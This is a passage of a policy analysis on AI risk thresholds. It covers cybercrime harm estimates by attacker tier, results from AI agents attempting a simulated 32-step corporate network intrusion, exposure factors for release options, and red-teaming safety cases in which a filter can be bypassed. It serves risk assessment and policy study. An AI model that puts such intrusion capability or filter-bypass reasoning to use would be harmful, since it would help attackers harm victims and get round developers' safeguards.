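| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons (2025 wording) | Actors with low to medium resources | Added expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (2025 wording) | None | Added expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making and using them |
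| Anthropic, new biological and chemical weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing a world-leading specialist |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds depend on ability, while Google DeepMind's depend on added harm. Expected harm depends on how many people would attack, so Google DeepMind's wording seems to require an estimate of that number. But its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes assessing the harm that could result if "a relevant threat actor" receives uplift in a given scenario, which assumes there is an attacker instead of estimating how many there would be.

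The number Anthropic mentions, "hundreds", refers to the specialists whom AI would replace. The company also recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue this without saying how likely a catastrophe was to begin with.

Anthropic's policy has had no threshold for hacking since February 2026, when the company dropped a category it had never finished defining. Jackson and colleagues point out that a separate Anthropic compliance document sets risk tiers for hacking. They also list other companies' thresholds. Amazon's and Microsoft's refer to attackers of low or moderate skill, while Meta's are based on outcomes such as large-scale fraud.

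### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to address catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* summarises both laws as covering risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under California's law, the damage must be to property and come from a single incident.

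These definitions set a threshold for the size of the harm but no numerical threshold for its probability, so ranking risks by them can give a different order from ranking by expected harm. If AI enabled 100,000 extra frauds a year costing $10,000 each, it would add $1 billion a year in harm without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds only $100 million a year in expected harm, but the attack would far exceed the legal threshold. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with the legal definitions in separate documents.

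California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to meet an industry-wide standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes such a standard, which would express developers' different thresholds as expected harm.

### Dividing $500 billion among five tiers

For cybercrime, the four researchers sort attackers into five tiers, AT1 to AT5. They adapted these from RAND's OC levels, which describe people who steal model weights, to cover people who use AI against other victims.

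The starting point is a 2026 estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on security. It includes the cost of defences but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but that figure covers only what victims reported.

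The researchers divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, two per tier. For password phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% would succeed, adding $19.2 billion in losses.

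| Tier | Kinds of attack | Baseline harm per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| AT2 | Payment fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| AT4 | Unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
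| AT5 | Attacks on infrastructure or a whole nation | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The tiers count attacks rather than attackers. Murray and colleagues keep the number of actors separate from the number of attempts each makes, but this model combines them, so it cannot show whether the extra phishing comes from new criminals or from existing ones making more attempts. Police would respond differently to each.

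### A simulated attack on a company network

The success rate for AT3 comes from a test in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Each model in the table could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
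| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute found three successes in ten. Ten runs are too few to rank the two best models, which had two and six successes. If they were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still occur about 17% of the time. A score of zero is also weak evidence that a model can't do the task. The researchers list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs about one time in 18.

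The researchers propose that any model able to complete the full attack should trigger stronger safeguards. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This precaution doesn't work, because the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would trigger the rule 40% of the time in a ten-run test and more than 99% of the time in a 100-run test. The researchers do recommend fixing the number of runs in advance. They also recommend fixing the token budget, because models complete more of the attack when they can use more tokens.

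### How access changes the estimate

The researchers multiply each tier's added harm by an exposure factor to account for the release condition. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights, because users who download the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

| Release condition | AT1 | AT3 | AT5 | Added harm per year, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
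| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetting rises with the attacker's skill. The researchers assume that only 1% of AT1 attackers would pass an identity check, while nearly all AT5 attackers would, since states can set up front companies. The factor for safety filters falls as skill rises, which would mean that filters hinder states more than amateurs. A filter might recognise a request for an advanced exploit more easily than one for an ordinary email. But many respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey expected refusals to stop mainly hobbyists and lone professionals.

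The researchers use $1 billion a year, the amount in California's law, as a reference level. To reach it from $67.9 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The limit would be 7.4% at the low end of the range for global cybercrime and 0.7% at the high end. The researchers call these figures targets for auditors and do not claim that any existing safeguards meet them.

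### Testing the 1.5% result

The conclusion that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion depends very little on the model's details. That reference level is only 0.2% of the $500 billion cost of cybercrime, so any tool that raised the cost by more than 0.2% would exceed it. An AI model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion by the researchers' calculation, because most of the harm comes from the AT1 and AT2 attacks, which the simulation doesn't test. A limit that low hardly helps to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

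It also compares an annual total with a legal limit for one incident, as the researchers acknowledge. In their model, only the two AT5 attacks cost more than $1 billion each. Multiplying the assumed extra attempts by their success rates gives about 0.0026 extra successes a year, or one in 380 years. The same inputs put public access 68 times above the reference level by yearly cost, but make an additional billion-dollar incident very unlikely.

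The researchers chose all the inputs below the $500 billion total by their own judgement and adjusted them to add up to it. Some look implausible. For attacks on a whole nation, they assume 12 attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10 billion of damage from each success, which would mean more than one attack a year as costly as NotPetya. They also put the cost of ransomware against smaller firms at $55 billion a year. But Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransoms in 2024, and if ransoms are about a fifth of victims' losses, as in SaferAI's model, all ransomware cost only about $4 billion that year.

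The estimate of AI's effect could also be too low, because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If the attacks that would have happened anyway in AT1 to AT3 also succeeded at the higher rates, AI would add about $164 billion in harm, and the limit on exposure would fall from 1.5% to 0.6%. This omission seems serious, since experienced criminals already use AI. But the estimate could also be too high, because it leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. The researchers calculate that if better defences prevented half of the added harm from AT1 and AT2, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

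The model's treatment of elite attackers matters most for the choice between public and vetted access. In the model, AI adds almost no expected harm in AT4 and AT5 because the researchers assume it mainly attracts less skilled people to difficult attacks, where they usually fail. Yet according to Jackson and colleagues, the state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used AI for 80–90% of its tactical work. If AI raised the total damage from existing AT4 and AT5 attacks by about 13%, the estimated harm under vetted access would rise from $0.32 billion to $1 billion. Vetting would do much less to stop the attackers responsible for that increase than it does to keep amateurs out.

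Another simplification is that the chance of success at each step of an attack doesn't depend on the attacker's tier. In the researchers' worked example, AT2 ransomware gangs and AT3 intruders have identical chances of entering a network, running code, gaining privileges, moving between computers and collecting data. Even within a tier, using the average chance at each step can be misleading. Suppose half of the groups have a 90% chance at each of five steps and half have a 30% chance. Multiplying the 60% average five times gives an 8% chance of completing the attack, but the average chance across the groups is actually 30%, because those that pass the early steps are mostly the ones with a 90% chance at each step.

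This simplification does not affect the $67.9 billion total. For AT3, the researchers use Mythos Preview's 60% success rate in the simulation instead of the 8.4% they get by multiplying the probabilities of steps borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion. The researchers say they have not resolved this sevenfold difference between the two rates.

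The researchers justify the proposed trigger by the change from models that never complete the simulated attack to models that sometimes do. They state that it does not depend on the harm estimate, so it would still hold even if every one of these dollar figures were wrong. But this also means that the number of attacks has no influence on which models enter the higher tier and affects only the advice about access.

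### Why biology has no number

The researchers tried the same approach for biological weapons, with four types of actor ranging from novices with basic scientific training to state programmes, but stopped before calculating expected deaths. For cybercrime, researchers can at least use records of attacks to correct a bad estimate. No sophisticated modern biological attack has succeeded, so they have no data to check their estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of completing every step or the resulting deaths.

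They also found no biological test comparable to the simulated network attack. Written tests cover planning and troubleshooting well, but models have reached the top scores on some of them. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials, people scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a twofold increase as its warning level. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published scores had no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

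The researchers describe a threshold that someone could set later, rather than giving a number now. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might be a doubling of the overall chance of success, with most of the increase coming from the stages that now stop attackers, such as obtaining materials and delivering the weapon. Improvements in planning, where AI already helps a great deal, would not be enough to meet it.

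Righetti published numbers for lone attackers, so a calculation is possible despite the lack of data. But his highest estimate of intent among PhDs alone was 100 times his lowest, and a tier boundary would need to fall inside ranges that wide. The proposed doubling avoids estimating intent by leaving out the number of attackers, so it no longer measures expected harm. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of success matters much less than doubling a 10% chance, unless far more people would try.

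The researchers base their threshold on mass-casualty attacks, following the companies' wording, but California's legal definition sets the limit at 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model could help with an attack that the law counts as catastrophic and still fall below the researchers' threshold.

### The same safeguard against different attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot do the dangerous task. If the model can do it, the developer needs a case based on red teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may work much harder than the testers, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

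Red teaming shows how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability. Shah and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk. The relationship depends partly on which attackers could make the necessary effort. In the invented example from the start, Model A added 90 units of harm a year by helping 10,000 unskilled attackers, and Model B added 500 by helping five elite ones who attack every year. Suppose both models have a filter that an expert can bypass in a week, and that 2% of the unskilled attackers and all the elite ones manage to bypass it.

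| | Without the filter | With the filter | After someone publishes the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 1.8 | 45 |
| Model B | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If the boundary between two tiers is 20 units, the filter moves Model A into the lower tier but leaves Model B where it was. Once someone publishes the bypass and half of the unskilled attackers use it, Model A returns to the higher tier, even though the model hasn't changed. A tier that accounts for safeguards therefore needs continued monitoring, whereas an inability case can last until someone finds a better way to use the model.

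Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction but does not count attackers. For known weapons, it recommends safeguards that work against individuals and relatively small teams. For new weapons, it recommends making it unlikely that even well-funded teams could reliably bypass the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model.

These estimates also assume that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The added risk may have been small, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and more is known about them. But a calculation that applied the filters' benefit to all of Anthropic's traffic would have been wrong, and outsiders learned of the gap only when the company disclosed it in August.

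### The case for simple capability triggers

An outside auditor can run the simulated network attack on any model and get a result within an agreed budget. To check the factor for vetted access, the auditor would need the company's private data on false identities, stolen accounts, bypassed filters and the security of the model's weights. Even with perfect data, the auditor could not tell how many people want to attack. A company that wanted to release a model could therefore choose a low estimate of that number that nobody could disprove.

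Capability triggers can also be acted on quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It based this on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. Estimating the number of attackers would have taken much longer and probably would not have changed those first steps.

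A shared trigger would also treat competitors alike. GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High level in April 2026, which led to new safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did at least as well in the simulated attack, but Anthropic had no hacking threshold, so its decision to restrict the model to vetted organisations was voluntary.

Applying these triggers still requires judgement. Anthropic said of its threshold for known biological weapons that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". The triggers also include an unstated guess about attackers. A company that sets its threshold at help for novices assumes that novices are numerous and willing enough to matter.

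The main weakness of capability thresholds is that they can't distinguish between models that have crossed them. Two of the most capable models crossed one in April 2026 by completing the simulated attack. Developers still have to choose between public access, filters and vetted customers for each model, and that choice depends on who would get through and what they would do.
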